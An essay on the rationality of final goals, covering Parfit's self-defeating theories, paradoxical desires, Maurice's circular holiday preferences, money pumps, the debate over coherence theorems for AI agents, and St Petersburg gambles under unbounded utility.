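An AI that seems to abandon its final goal may only be doing what that goal now requires. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not come to see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal, and switch. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) reports answering that an AI that switched would never have had the goal of simply maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, and that goal would have required the switch.

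### Goals that aiming makes harder to reach

The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people who are too preoccupied with getting pleasure get less of it, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. For example, someone who keeps checking whether he is enjoying a concert is not listening to the music. Sidgwick thought that a sensible hedonist would not think about the aim all the time, but he didn't conclude that pleasure was the wrong thing to aim at.

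In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses states that are essentially by-products, meaning that trying to bring them about gets in the way. Falling asleep and behaving naturally are familiar examples. Some of these states are harder to reach by trying only because of how people's minds happen to work, and it is logically possible for someone to fall asleep at will. For others, the obstacle is logical. Suppose a man on his way to a dinner plans to make an unplanned remark there. No possible world contains a remark that he has both planned and not planned, so his intention fails the joint satisfiability test. He can still intend to become someone who makes unplanned remarks, perhaps by drinking some wine.

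Happiness is more like sleep, but a person who takes Sidgwick's paradox too far can still end up inconsistent. Suppose Edith intends to be happy next year and believes that she will be happy only if she does not now intend to be. In any world where she is happy next year and her belief is true, she does not now have that intention, which contradicts the description of her attitudes. She fails the test just as the traveller with no intention of buying a ticket does. But few people hold so strong a belief. If Edith believes only that she must stop aiming at happiness by the spring, her attitudes are consistent, because she can aim at it now, stop in March, and be happy.

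If Edith does have the stronger belief, she may resolve the conflict by dropping either the intention or the belief, because the requirement is wide-scope. Her case is unusual because, if her belief is true, dropping the intention would also remove an obstacle to what she intended.

### Parfit on self-defeating theories

Parfit discusses the same problem for theories about what people have reason to do. His main example is the self-interest theory, according to which each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him will, on the whole, achieve them less well.

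Parfit sets aside cases of incompetence. If a thief steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, and often gets caught, the fault lies with him, not the theory. Parfit is interested in cases where a person never does what is worse for him, but is worse off because he is that sort of person.

Kate, a writer, is a hedonist about her own interests, but she most wants to write the best books she can. Caring this much makes the work rewarding, but it also leads her to work until she collapses, and she is then depressed for a while. If she worked a little less, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. But she would work less only if she cared much less about the books, and then the work would bore her and she would be less happy than she is now.

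For readers who are not hedonists, Parfit describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver around, a stranger, a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would be better off not paying. The stranger can tell that he wouldn't pay, and drives away. The man would have been better off if he had been the kind of person who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

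Parfit says the self-interest theory does not therefore fail by its own standards. On the theory, the supremely rational disposition is that of someone who never acts against his own interests. But the theory gives each person the aim that his life go well, not the aim of being rational, and this gives Kate and the driver a reason to have some other disposition, if they can. Kate will sometimes act irrationally by the theory's standard, but she can accept this because the motives that lead her to do so are better for her overall.

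The theory could even imply that everyone should stop believing it. If people could never deceive each other, for instance, everyone might do better believing that it is rational to keep promises even at a loss. Parfit would then call the theory self-effacing, but he denies that this would make it false, because a theory's truth does not depend on whether people benefit from believing it. He admits that the truth about rationality would then be depressingly convoluted and that one might hope for something simpler, but that hope is not a reason to reject the theory.

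Parfit also asks when a theory is directly self-defeating, meaning that people who successfully follow it thereby do worse at the aims it gives them. This can't happen to a single agent with a single goal at a single time, because successfully following the goal means doing what best achieves it. But it can happen to a group. Suppose each of two mothers can give either one apple to her own child or two to the other's child. Whatever the other mother does, each gets her own child one more apple by choosing the first option. But if both choose it, each child gets one apple, whereas each would get two if both chose the second.

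Each mother's goal is consistent, and each acts correctly on it. Parfit thinks cases like this give us reason to revise common-sense morality, with its special duties to our own children, because a morality is meant for a whole group to follow. A mother's wish for her own child is not, so the two mothers have a reason to make an agreement, but neither has a reason to think her goal irrational.

### Giving up a goal for its own sake

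Parfit's defence of self-effacing theories does not apply directly to final goals, because goals are neither true nor false. But some goals are self-effacing, meaning that an agent would achieve them better by no longer aiming at them, and these goals have a similar defence.

Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker. The captor can read the paperclip maker's final goal in its source code, and offers it a choice. If the paperclip maker refuses to change its goal to preserving ecosystems, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the paperclip maker agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

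Miller and colleagues give the rule for such choices: an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its present one. Here the comparison is between

*the expected number of paperclips if it changes its goal*

and

*the expected number of paperclips if it keeps its goal.*

Changing brings about 10^17 paperclips and keeping brings almost none, so the AI rewrites its goal. Usually the comparison comes out the other way, since an agent that still wants paperclips will go on making them. The exceptions mostly arise where others can see, at least partly, what the agent wants, and treat it accordingly. (Häggström adds that the example works on both of the classical decision theories, causal and evidential, but apparently not on functional decision theory, a newer and disputed rival designed partly to resist blackmail.)

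The AI's attitudes are never inconsistent. It wants paperclips when it chooses to change its goal, and the change gets it paperclips. Afterwards it wants to preserve ecosystems, and it acts on that. The change was worth making by the standard of the original goal, so it can hardly show that the original goal was flawed.

Nor does it show that the new goal is any better. Parfit makes the corresponding point about beliefs with a story. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One always carries out his threats, and has made the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave turns himself into someone who always ignores threats, which requires making himself believe that ignoring them is always rational. The change is a reasonable gamble, because the master now has nothing to gain by threatening him. But one day the master forgets this and threatens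 to blow them both up over a coconut. The slave ignores him, and they both die.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to acquire the belief, although the belief was false. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips can have an excellent reason to start caring about ecosystems if doing so would lead to many more paperclips, but this doesn't show that ecosystems are worth caring about.

### A desire for its own frustration

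Some goals seem to be self-undermining in a much stricter sense. Suppose Frank has a desire, D, and what he desires is that D itself should not come true. A contradiction follows in three steps:

1. A desire comes true if and only if what the person desires is the case.
2. What Frank desires, in having D, is that D does not come true.
3. So D comes true if and only if D does not come true.

By step 3, D comes true if and only if it does not. The reasoning is the same as in the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "this sentence is false".

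Hobbes's desire to square the circle fails in every possible world, because none contains a squared circle, but it fails without contradiction. D can be neither satisfied nor unsatisfied without contradiction, so if the three steps are sound, no possible world contains anyone who has D. A natural response is that Frank only seems to have a desire. The words "I want this very want not to come true" would then express no desire, just as some philosophers think the liar sentence makes no claim. But in that case consistency has not ruled out a final goal, because Frank never had one.

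This response is harder to accept when two people are involved. Suppose Alf's strongest wish is that Bert's strongest wish, whatever it is, does not come true. Bert is devoted to Alf, and his strongest wish is that Alf's strongest wish comes true. Then Alf's wish comes true if and only if Bert's does not, and Bert's comes true if and only if Alf's does. So Alf's wish comes true if and only if it does not.

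Spite and devotion are ordinary, and there would have been no paradox if Bert had wished for a yacht. It would be strange if Alf's having a wish at all depended on what Bert wanted. If there is a fault here, it lies in the combination of their wishes rather than in the structure of either man's mind, so Alf couldn't find it by examining his own mind alone.

### Wanting to be badly off

A less contrived example that has troubled philosophers of welfare is a man who feels very guilty and wants his own life to go badly. On many views of what makes a life go badly, this desire is sad but consistent. If welfare depends on pleasure and pain, for instance, he wants more pain than pleasure and may well get it.

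It is different if welfare consists in getting what one wants. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* states the simplest version of this view: getting what we want is good in itself for us, and not getting it is bad in itself. Most of its defenders add that stronger desires count for more. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* points out that people can certainly want to be badly off, but on this view, given certain assumptions, supposing that someone does leads to a contradiction.

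Suppose the guilty man's desire to be badly off has a strength of 10, so it adds 10 to his welfare if it is satisfied and subtracts 10 if it isn't. Suppose also that he is badly off if his total welfare is below zero. The outcome then depends on how far his other desires are satisfied.

| Welfare from his other desires | Total if the desire comes true | Total if it does not | Consistent outcome |
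|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | −25 | The desire comes true |
| 0 | 10 | −10 | None |
| 15 | 25 | 5 | The desire does not come true |

In the middle row, if the desire comes true, his total is 10, so he is not badly off and the desire has not come true. If it does not come true, his total is −10, so he is badly off and the desire has come true. The same contradiction arises whenever his other desires contribute at least −10 but less than 10.

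Ben Bradley pressed this problem in *A Paradox for Some Theories of Welfare* (2007) and argued that no defence of the theories it affects is fully successful. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends the desire theory against objections based on desires that seem defective, including pointless ones, base ones and the desire to be badly off. He argues that each is either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can allow. The theory can allow the case in the top row of the table. The man gets his wish to be badly off, which does him some good, but he is still badly off because so much else in his life has gone wrong. The theory still has to account for the case in the middle row.

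Skow (2009) offers one by letting desires be satisfied to a degree, depending on how close the person is to getting what he wants. In the middle row, suppose for simplicity that the desire is fully satisfied at a total of −10, not satisfied at all at 10, and proportionally satisfied in between. Suppose also that a half-satisfied desire neither adds to his welfare nor reduces it. Then a total of 0 is consistent. It is halfway between −10 and 10, so the desire is half satisfied, which leaves his total at 0.

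This works as long as coming close to what one wants partly satisfies the desire. The guilty man might insist that he wants to be below zero and that coming close is no use to him. Skow would have to say that coming close still partly satisfies the man's desire, whatever the man thinks.

Participants in this debate accept that someone can want to be badly off, and they reject or repair theories of welfare that conflict with this. That seems right. The man's desire leads to a contradiction only when we add a particular account of what being badly off is. Even if that account is correct, he may never have heard of it, or may reject it, and then his own attitudes are consistent.

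### Intending to have no intentions

The joint satisfiability test does rule out some single goals of this general kind. Suppose a man on a meditation retreat intends, at noon, to have no intentions at noon. His goal can meet the test's first condition, since there are possible worlds in which he has no intentions at noon. But in all of those worlds he lacks this intention too, so the goal fails the second condition, that he must still have it.

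Of the single goals considered so far, the meditator's is the clearest success for the coherence-only standard. Frank's desire may not be a desire at all, but people can surely form the meditator's intention, at least if they don't think about it too hard. An observer can see what is wrong with it without waiting two centuries for a proof or having an opinion about whether an empty mind is worth having.

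The requirement of success is easier to drop for desires. Suppose the man merely wants, at noon, to have no wants at noon. If a desire fits the world only when the person gets what he wants, he fails the test. He passes on Fullhart and Martinez's second reading, because a mind without wants could be desirable even in a world where he doesn't have one. Verdejo's norms do not forbid the desire either. A mind without wants is not contradictory and conflicts only with the fact that he wants it.

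The meditator can also keep nearly all of his goal by changing when it applies. If he intends at noon to have no intentions from one o'clock onwards, he passes the test, because there is a possible world in which he has that intention at noon and no intentions from one o'clock onwards.

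## Preferring Rome, the mountains and home in a circle

Preferences more often fail in combination, unlike the meditator's intention, which fails by itself. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) discusses a traveller called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But if he has to choose between home and the mountains, he prefers the mountains. Suppose he values each of these holidays for its own sake. None of the three preferences is strange by itself, but together they form a circle, so whichever holiday he picks, he prefers another.

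Broome calls someone a Humean if she thinks that no single preference can be irrational. An extreme Humean thinks that no pattern of preferences can be irrational either, while a moderate Humean thinks that some patterns are, and Maurice's circle is the usual example. Moderate Humeanism is, in effect, the coherence-only standard applied to preferences. Broome argues that a moderate Humean who thinks carefully about Maurice must either become an extreme one or give up Humeanism.

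### Transitivity and completeness

Maurice violates transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. He satisfies completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Transitivity looks like a strong requirement. Ten holidays make 45 pairs, so someone who is never indifferent could have any of about 35 trillion patterns of preference. Only 3,628,800 of these are transitive.

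Real people do have circular preferences. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, describes an experiment in which college students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and a job paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. The experimenters later asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as attractive as the job with 15, and most students named a figure above $36,500. Take a student who said $38,000. To her, the job with 15 days is as good as 5 days at $38,000, which is better than 5 days at $36,500. But she chose the $36,500 job over the one with 15 days.

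### A money pump for Maurice

Suppose Maurice plans to stay at home, and a travel agent charges him £10 for each change of plan. His preferences are strong enough that he will pay the fee to get a holiday he prefers.

1. He pays £10 to go to the mountains instead of staying at home.
2. He pays £10 to go to Rome instead of the mountains.
3. He pays £10 to stay at home instead of going to Rome.

Maurice is back where he started with £30 less, and the travel agent can begin again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to a person but together leave them worse off by their own preferences. The argument assumes only that Maurice would rather keep his £30, not that money is worth having. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) points out that the payment could be in anything the person cares about. He also assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another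 would give up something, however little, to get it, so Maurice can't avoid the money pump by refusing ever to pay.

If Maurice didn't know what was coming, falling into such a trap does little to show that he is irrational, because people who know more than we do can exploit us even when we are rational. So suppose he knows about all three offers in advance, and knows that refusing one ends the trading. He can then work backwards. If he swapped the mountains for Rome, he would go on to swap Rome for home and end up £30 poorer. He would rather be in the mountains, so he will refuse the swap to Rome. He therefore pays £10 to go to the mountains and stops, having bought something he prefers to what he had.

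Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he has another that works on people with foresight. In this one, accepting an offer ends the trading and refusing one brings the next. Maurice again starts out planning to stay at home, and only the first offer has a fee.

| Offer | If Maurice accepts | If he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He stays at home, £10 poorer | He gets offer 2 and ends up in Rome | Accepts |
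| 2 | He goes to Rome | He gets offer 3 and ends up in the mountains | Accepts |
| 3 | He goes to the mountains | He stays at home for nothing | Accepts |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. Maurice would accept offer 3, because he prefers the mountains to home. Knowing this, he would treat offer 2 as a choice between Rome and the mountains, and take Rome. So he treats offer 1 as a choice between Rome and staying at home with £10 less, and he pays to stay at home. He could have stayed at home for nothing by refusing all three offers.

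An earlier version, in which the trader repeats rejected offers, required the agent to trust his own future rationality even after he had made an irrational choice. This version does not, because the rational choice ends the trading at once. Maurice only needs to be rational, and to expect to stay rational, as long as he has made no mistake. If adding the same small bonus to every option would not change his preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until he pays more than $1,000,000.

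Maurice could still resolve to refuse every offer. At offer 3, he would prefer the mountains but keep to his plan and stay at home without paying anything. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. By offer 3, Maurice can reach only home and the mountains, and he prefers the mountains. Gustafsson also argues that the policy of sticking to plans has problems when it is spelled out in detail.

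Many people would reject the separability principle, since they think that making a plan can be a reason to keep to it. The principle also does more than ban clashing attitudes, because it concerns how to choose over time. But Gustafsson can fairly reply that he is criticising Maurice's preferences, not his choice at offer 1, which is sensible given those preferences. Maurice needs resolve only because his preferences go in a circle. Someone who ranked home first, Rome second and the mountains third would stay at home without paying, and would need no resolve to do so.

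### Incomplete preferences and the dispute over coherence theorems

Maurice has a preference between every pair of holidays, but Grace's preferences are incomplete. She has two job offers, one as a cellist and one as a vet, and she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 for the cellist's job would make her prefer it, and it doesn't. She would rather be a cellist with the £100 than without it, but she can't rank either of these against being a vet.

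Suppose Grace starts with the cellist's job and the £100. She may swap them for the vet's job, since she doesn't prefer what she has. She may then swap the vet's job for the cellist's job without the £100, which she likes less than what she started with. But she could refuse either swap without going against her preferences, whereas Maurice would go against his by refusing any swap in his circle.

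AI safety researchers have argued about cases like this because they want to predict what very capable artificial agents will be like. Many appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent either acts as if it were maximising expected utility or is liable to adopt a strategy that is worse than another available to it. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. The theorems people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but not that an agent who violates the axioms will lose anything. Money pumps are arguments for that second claim, but they rest on substantive assumptions, and Thornley thinks a crucial one is probably false.

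One answer is that a trader can exploit Grace's lack of preference between the two jobs, since she has no grounds for objecting if the trader always swaps them in the direction that costs her money. Thornley describes how she could protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she turned down earlier. After giving up the cellist's job with the £100 for the vet's job, Grace will refuse to swap the vet's job for the cellist's job without the £100. This never requires her to act against a preference, because she has none between those last two options.

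Critics have asked how a policy of choosing the vet's job over the plain cellist's job differs from preferring it. If the two are the same, Grace's preferences become more complete as she trades. They seem to differ, since Grace must keep the vet's job only because she gave up the £100. If the trader had begun by offering her the two plain jobs, she could have taken either. The policy does break Gustafsson's separability principle, because it lets an offer that is no longer available affect what Grace may choose now. But anyone who thinks Maurice may stick to a plan should accept Grace's policy too.

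johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, offers a small theorem of the disputed kind, for a setting in which each action fully determines what happens next and the values that matter are those of the state at some final time. Imagine an agent in this setting that could move to any state it liked but always stays where it is. Whatever state it is in, it passes up all the others, so it can be maximising value only if every state is equally valuable. An agent with incomplete preferences might well behave like this. But it never ends up with anything it likes less than what it had, so the fact that it isn't maximising anything does not show that it has made a mistake.

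Completeness also looks less like a consistency requirement than transitivity does. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood counts completeness among the "structure axioms" and transitivity among the axioms of coherence. A missing preference doesn't conflict with anything. Grace may love both music and animals for their own sakes, and it would be odd to call her inconsistent because she can't say which she loves more.

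### Preference as a belief about what is better

Fullhart and Martinez derive transitivity without relying on traders. They suggest that preferring one thing to another involves believing that the first is better, all things considered. On this view, Maurice believes that home is better than Rome, Rome is better than the mountains, and the mountains are better than home. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, and at least one of his beliefs is false in each. The same is true of rankings with ties. His preferences therefore fail the joint satisfiability test.

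On this account Maurice is incoherent even if no travel agent ever exploits him, which seems right, since his preferences looked odd before anyone charged him a fee. But this result depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, one possible world can satisfy all three of Maurice's preferences, because he can face the three pairs on different weekends and choose each time as he is disposed to. The argument also assumes that "better than" is transitive, which the philosopher Larry Temkin has disputed.

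A Humean has a more serious reason to be wary of the view that preferring something means believing it is better. On that view, Hume's man who prefers his own acknowledged lesser good has contradictory beliefs, although Hume thought there was nothing contrary to reason in his preference. Preferences could also be false. Ben, who prefers turning pebbles to feeding hungry children, would have to believe that turning pebbles is better, and his critics could tell him he is mistaken without finding any inconsistency in his mind.

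Wedgwood argues that this problem affects Humean decision theory generally. He thinks preferences as Humeans understand them need not be transitive, even in an ideally rational person. Another understanding does require them to be transitive, but it makes rational choice a matter of maximising expected goodness, and is no longer Humean. Broome thinks of preference as a kind of comparative desire, but in a summary included in *Publications to 5 July 2023*, he finds it hard to distinguish reasoning with preferences from reasoning with beliefs about what is better.

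### Broome's dilemma

Maurice has a defence that nobody has yet let him make. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets it out. Maurice thinks that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Nobody would call him a coward for staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. So he counts staying at home as two different outcomes, and ranks four outcomes in all, from best to worst:

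1. staying at home after refusing Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going to the mountains
4. staying at home after refusing the mountains.

This ranking gives all three of his original choices and contains no circle. It also protects him from the travel agent. In the pump with a fee for every swap, the mountains are on offer from the start, so staying at home would always be cowardly. Maurice may pay to go to the mountains and pay again to go to Rome, but he will not pay to go home. In Gustafsson's pump, he refuses to pay to stay at home and takes the free trip to Rome.

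Redescribing the options like this is often reasonable. Mamou borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the host offers both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a circle only if we ignore the difference between taking a big apple and taking the bigger of two apples from the host.

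But anyone whose preferences form a circle can use the same defence. If we describe each outcome in the ten-holiday example by both what the traveller gets and what he refuses, each outcome comes up in only one choice. For example, "home, having refused Rome" comes up only in the choice between home and Rome. Preferences can form a circle only if they have outcomes in common, and these preferences have none, so transitivity now permits all 35 trillion patterns.

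Transitivity still applies to comparisons that nobody could face in practice, such as the one between staying at home after refusing Rome and staying at home after refusing the mountains. But Broome concludes that it no longer constrains what he calls practical preferences. A moderate Humean who allows every distinction between options must therefore accept any pattern of choices, as an extreme Humean does.

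The alternative is to disallow some distinctions. According to Mamou, Broome suggests two ways of doing this:

- *Principle of individuation*: a difference makes two outcomes distinct if it could be rational to prefer one of them because of it. Without such a difference, they are the same outcome.
- *Requirement of indifference*: outcomes may differ in other ways too, but rationality then requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

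Suppose it is not rational to care about looking like a coward. The principle of individuation then counts Maurice's two ways of staying at home as the same outcome, so his circle returns. The requirement of indifference counts them as different outcomes but requires him to rank them equally, so the circle returns under that rule too. If it is rational to care about looking like a coward, there is nothing wrong with Maurice's preferences. To apply either rule, we have to know whether it is rational to care about looking like a coward.

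A Humean can't use that criterion, because it is substantive. On her view, as far as rationality goes, everyone has what Broome calls "the right to prefer anything to anything else", so long as the preference is consistent with their other preferences.

The same problem arises for money pumps. Maurice might say that he prefers Rome to staying at home £10 poorer when he could have stayed at home for nothing. He would then refuse to pay at offer 1, and Gustafsson's pump would not work. Gustafsson sees this and adopts a rule much like Broome's, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept for free what one has paid for. Perhaps it is, but saying so condemns a particular preference, which a Humean has promised not to do. Gustafsson also could not extend the ban to every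 concern about what one has turned down, because it would then apply to Sen's polite guest.

### How a Humean might answer

A Humean can reject some distinctions without any view about what matters. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme under which "200 people will be saved" to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But most also reject a programme under which "400 people will die" in favour of a one-in-three chance that nobody will die. If the two descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances, a Humean can say that they describe one outcome, and that people are inconsistent if they rank it differently depending on the description. This doesn't help with Maurice, because refusing Rome and refusing the mountains are different events.

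The philosopher James Dreier has a reply that does apply to Maurice. As Mamou reports it, we should ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean refusing the mountains. If he has never noticed that his preferences go in a circle, or has noticed but doesn't care about this difference, he is irrational after all. Dreier tests this with a choice Maurice could never face, between going to the mountains and staying at home after refusing Rome. If Maurice would prefer to stay at home, the ranking of four outcomes really is his own and not an excuse.

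The students with the job offers would probably fail a test of this kind, since few of them can have cared, for its own sake, whether they expressed their view of a job by choosing it or by naming a salary. So Dreier can judge Maurice consistent and the students inconsistent by knowing only what they care about, without having to know what is worth caring about.

Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong results for two other travellers. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Italy if she knows that she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Having that option changes how she feels about Rome, so there is no reason to expect her to pass a test about staying at home. Yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that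 she also happens to rank staying at home after refusing Rome above going skiing. She passes the test, but for a reason that doesn't explain her circular preferences.

Dreier could answer by asking about every outcome instead of just one. If we describe each outcome by what the traveller gets and what he refuses, three holidays give six outcomes and therefore fifteen comparisons. A traveller could face only three of these as real choices. Mamou finds it implausible that people should have to consider so many imaginary choices before they can count as rational. But people can have preferences without having considered them. For example, most people would rather have a warm bath than meet a crocodile, even if they have never compared the two.

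Mamou defends the Humean differently. Decision theory starts from a description of the agent's problem and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, three outcomes are enough, and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about looking like a coward, the description needs four outcomes, and his preferences are rational. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. But neither decision theory nor moderate Humeanism settles which one is, so if Maurice picks the wrong one, that isn't a fault in either theory. Mamou admits that an opponent of Hume could still raise the problem at the earlier stage of deciding how to describe the options.

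At that stage, though, the question is a factual one about what Maurice cares about. Philip Pettit makes the related suggestion that people want options because of their properties, and that these properties should determine which outcomes count as different. A Humean who follows Dreier or Pettit can say that circular choices are irrational unless something else the agent cares about explains them. This is a real constraint that doesn't depend on anyone's view of cowardice.

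However, it means we can no longer tell that Maurice is incoherent just from his three choices, because we also have to know why he makes them. And people with strange enough concerns will always count as coherent. A man who cares, for its own sake, whether the place he turned down begins with the letter R can choose exactly as Maurice does, and a Humean has to accept that he is coherent. If that seems absurd, it is absurd in the same way as Ben's wish to turn pebbles, which the Humean already accepts.

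### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

Suppose, then, that the Humean keeps transitivity and also accepts completeness. Decision theorists usually add two axioms about gambles:

- *Independence*: if you prefer A to B, you prefer a gamble that gives you A with some probability, and C otherwise, to a gamble that gives you B with the same probability, and C otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if you prefer A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that you find exactly as good as B.

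In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these four axioms has a utility function. This means that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit are a matter of choice. (Gustafsson thinks that money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.)

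We can measure Ben's utilities on a scale where a beach with every pebble turned has a utility of 1 and a beach with none turned has a utility of 0. Suppose he is indifferent between having half the pebbles turned for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of having them all turned and a 70% chance of having none turned. Having half of them turned then has a utility of 0.3. So he should prefer a coin toss between all and none, which has an expected utility of 0.5, to having half turned for certain.

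Ben would satisfy the axioms equally well if he had the same preferences about feeding all, half or none of the hungry children in a town. More generally, if a set of preferences satisfies the axioms, it will still satisfy them after any two outcomes are swapped wherever they occur. So if someone can consistently prefer a scratched finger to the destruction of the world, someone else can consistently prefer the reverse. The economist Maurice Allais, whom Kim quotes, accepted this without regret. He thought that consistency was the only test of the rationality of ends, and that ends were otherwise "completely arbitrary".

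Ben also cannot defend his goal by pointing out that it has a high utility for him. Wedgwood describes two interpretations of utility. On the first, utilities are only another way of describing Ben's preferences, so he would be saying that he prefers what he prefers. On the second, they measure how strongly he prefers it, but someone can have a very strong preference about which way up the pebbles lie.

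## As many happy lives as possible and other goals without an upper limit

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow Ben to care about pebbles as much as anyone cares about children. But a goal might still have a formal fault in how much value it gives to larger and larger amounts of something. Suppose Helen wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, for its own sake, and counts each extra life the same however many there already are. Two million happy lives are worth twice as much to her as one million. Her utility function is unbounded, which means that for any number, some outcome has a higher utility.

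Hardly anyone would call Helen's goal worthless or wicked, but several arguments seem to show that a rational agent can't have an unbounded utility function. If these arguments work, they rule out her goal because its value has no upper limit, without assuming anything about what happy lives are worth. They would also rule out wanting as many paperclips or as much pain as possible.

### A gamble better than any of its outcomes

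The arguments rely on the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. In Helen's version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the number of flips determines how many happy lives come into existence.

| First heads on flip | Chance | Happy lives | Chance × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
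| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 |

There are infinitely many possible numbers of flips, and each adds 1 to the expected number of lives, so the expected number is infinite. People often find this suspicious. One reader of the forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, which applies the problem to total welfare, objected that an expectation can't be infinite if every possible outcome is finite.

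Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, avoid adding up an infinite series by first considering a shortened gamble that yields nothing if heads has not come up within n flips. By ordinary arithmetic, its expected value is n lives. The full gamble is never worse than the shortened one and is sometimes better, so Helen must value it at more than n lives. Since n can be any number, she prefers the full gamble to any guaranteed number of lives. She would give up a trillion guaranteed happy lives for it, although the chance that it yields 16 or fewer is 15/16.

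So Helen values the gamble above every outcome it could have. No guaranteed outcome is exactly as good to her as the gamble, because anything she valued above every finite number of lives would also be better than the gamble, which always yields a finite number.

### Paying not to know

This causes trouble when Helen can learn how a gamble has turned out. Suppose she holds a St Petersburg gamble, X, and that a thousand other happy lives are already assured, from which she can pay fees. Someone is about to tell her how many lives X will yield. She may then keep X or swap it for Y, a second St Petersburg gamble with its own coin, at a fee of 100 lives. Alternatively, she can pay 50 lives now to avoid both the news and the offer. Russell and Isaacs describe a case like this with money, and the reasoning goes as follows:

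1. Whatever number of lives X turns out to yield, Helen will swap, because she values Y above that number plus 100.
2. She can therefore predict that if she hears the news, she will end up with Y minus 100 lives.
3. X and Y offer the same numbers of lives with the same chances, so she prefers X minus 50 lives to Y minus 100 lives.
4. She pays the 50 lives.

But she could have listened to the news and kept X, which would have left her with 50 more lives however the coins landed.

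Helen's position is much like that of Maurice, who paid to stay at home when he could have stayed there for nothing, except that her preferences do not go in a circle. She could also resolve in advance to keep X whatever she hears. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up on decision theory, since she would follow it once, when making the plan, and ignore it ever after. Anyone who thought Maurice could reasonably stick to a plan will find this objection less convincing.

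Another version involves no fees or later choices. Suppose a friend who shares Helen's goal has seen the result of X and may advise her but not reveal the result. The friend will tell her to swap X for Y. A second friend, who has seen only the result of Y, will tell her to keep X. Helen can predict both pieces of advice before either friend sees a result.

Russell and Isaacs trace the trouble to a principle that Helen violates:

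Under the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*, you should prefer A to B if you would prefer A to B given each possibility on a list. Exactly one of the possibilities must be true, and the list may be endless.

Whatever the result of X, Helen prefers Y, and whatever the result of Y, she prefers X. Under the principle, she should therefore prefer each gamble to the other. The statistician Leonard Savage made the version for finite lists a central part of decision theory. Helen satisfies that version, which is closely related to the independence axiom.

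### A gamble better than itself

The problem doesn't depend on the arithmetic of expected utility. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a proof that doesn't assume a utility function, or even that preferences are complete or transitive. The proof needs only a series of outcomes in which each is more than twice as good as the last. For Helen, the series could be 1, 3, 9, 27 lives, and so on. "More than twice as good" means that she prefers a coin toss between the larger number and nothing to the smaller number for certain.

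Consider a gamble with the prizes in the first column, and replace each prize with the coin toss in the third.

| Prize | Chance | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | a toss between nothing and 1 life |
| 1 life | 1/4 | a toss between nothing and 3 lives |
| 3 lives | 1/8 | a toss between nothing and 9 lives |
| 9 lives | 1/16 | a toss between nothing and 27 lives |

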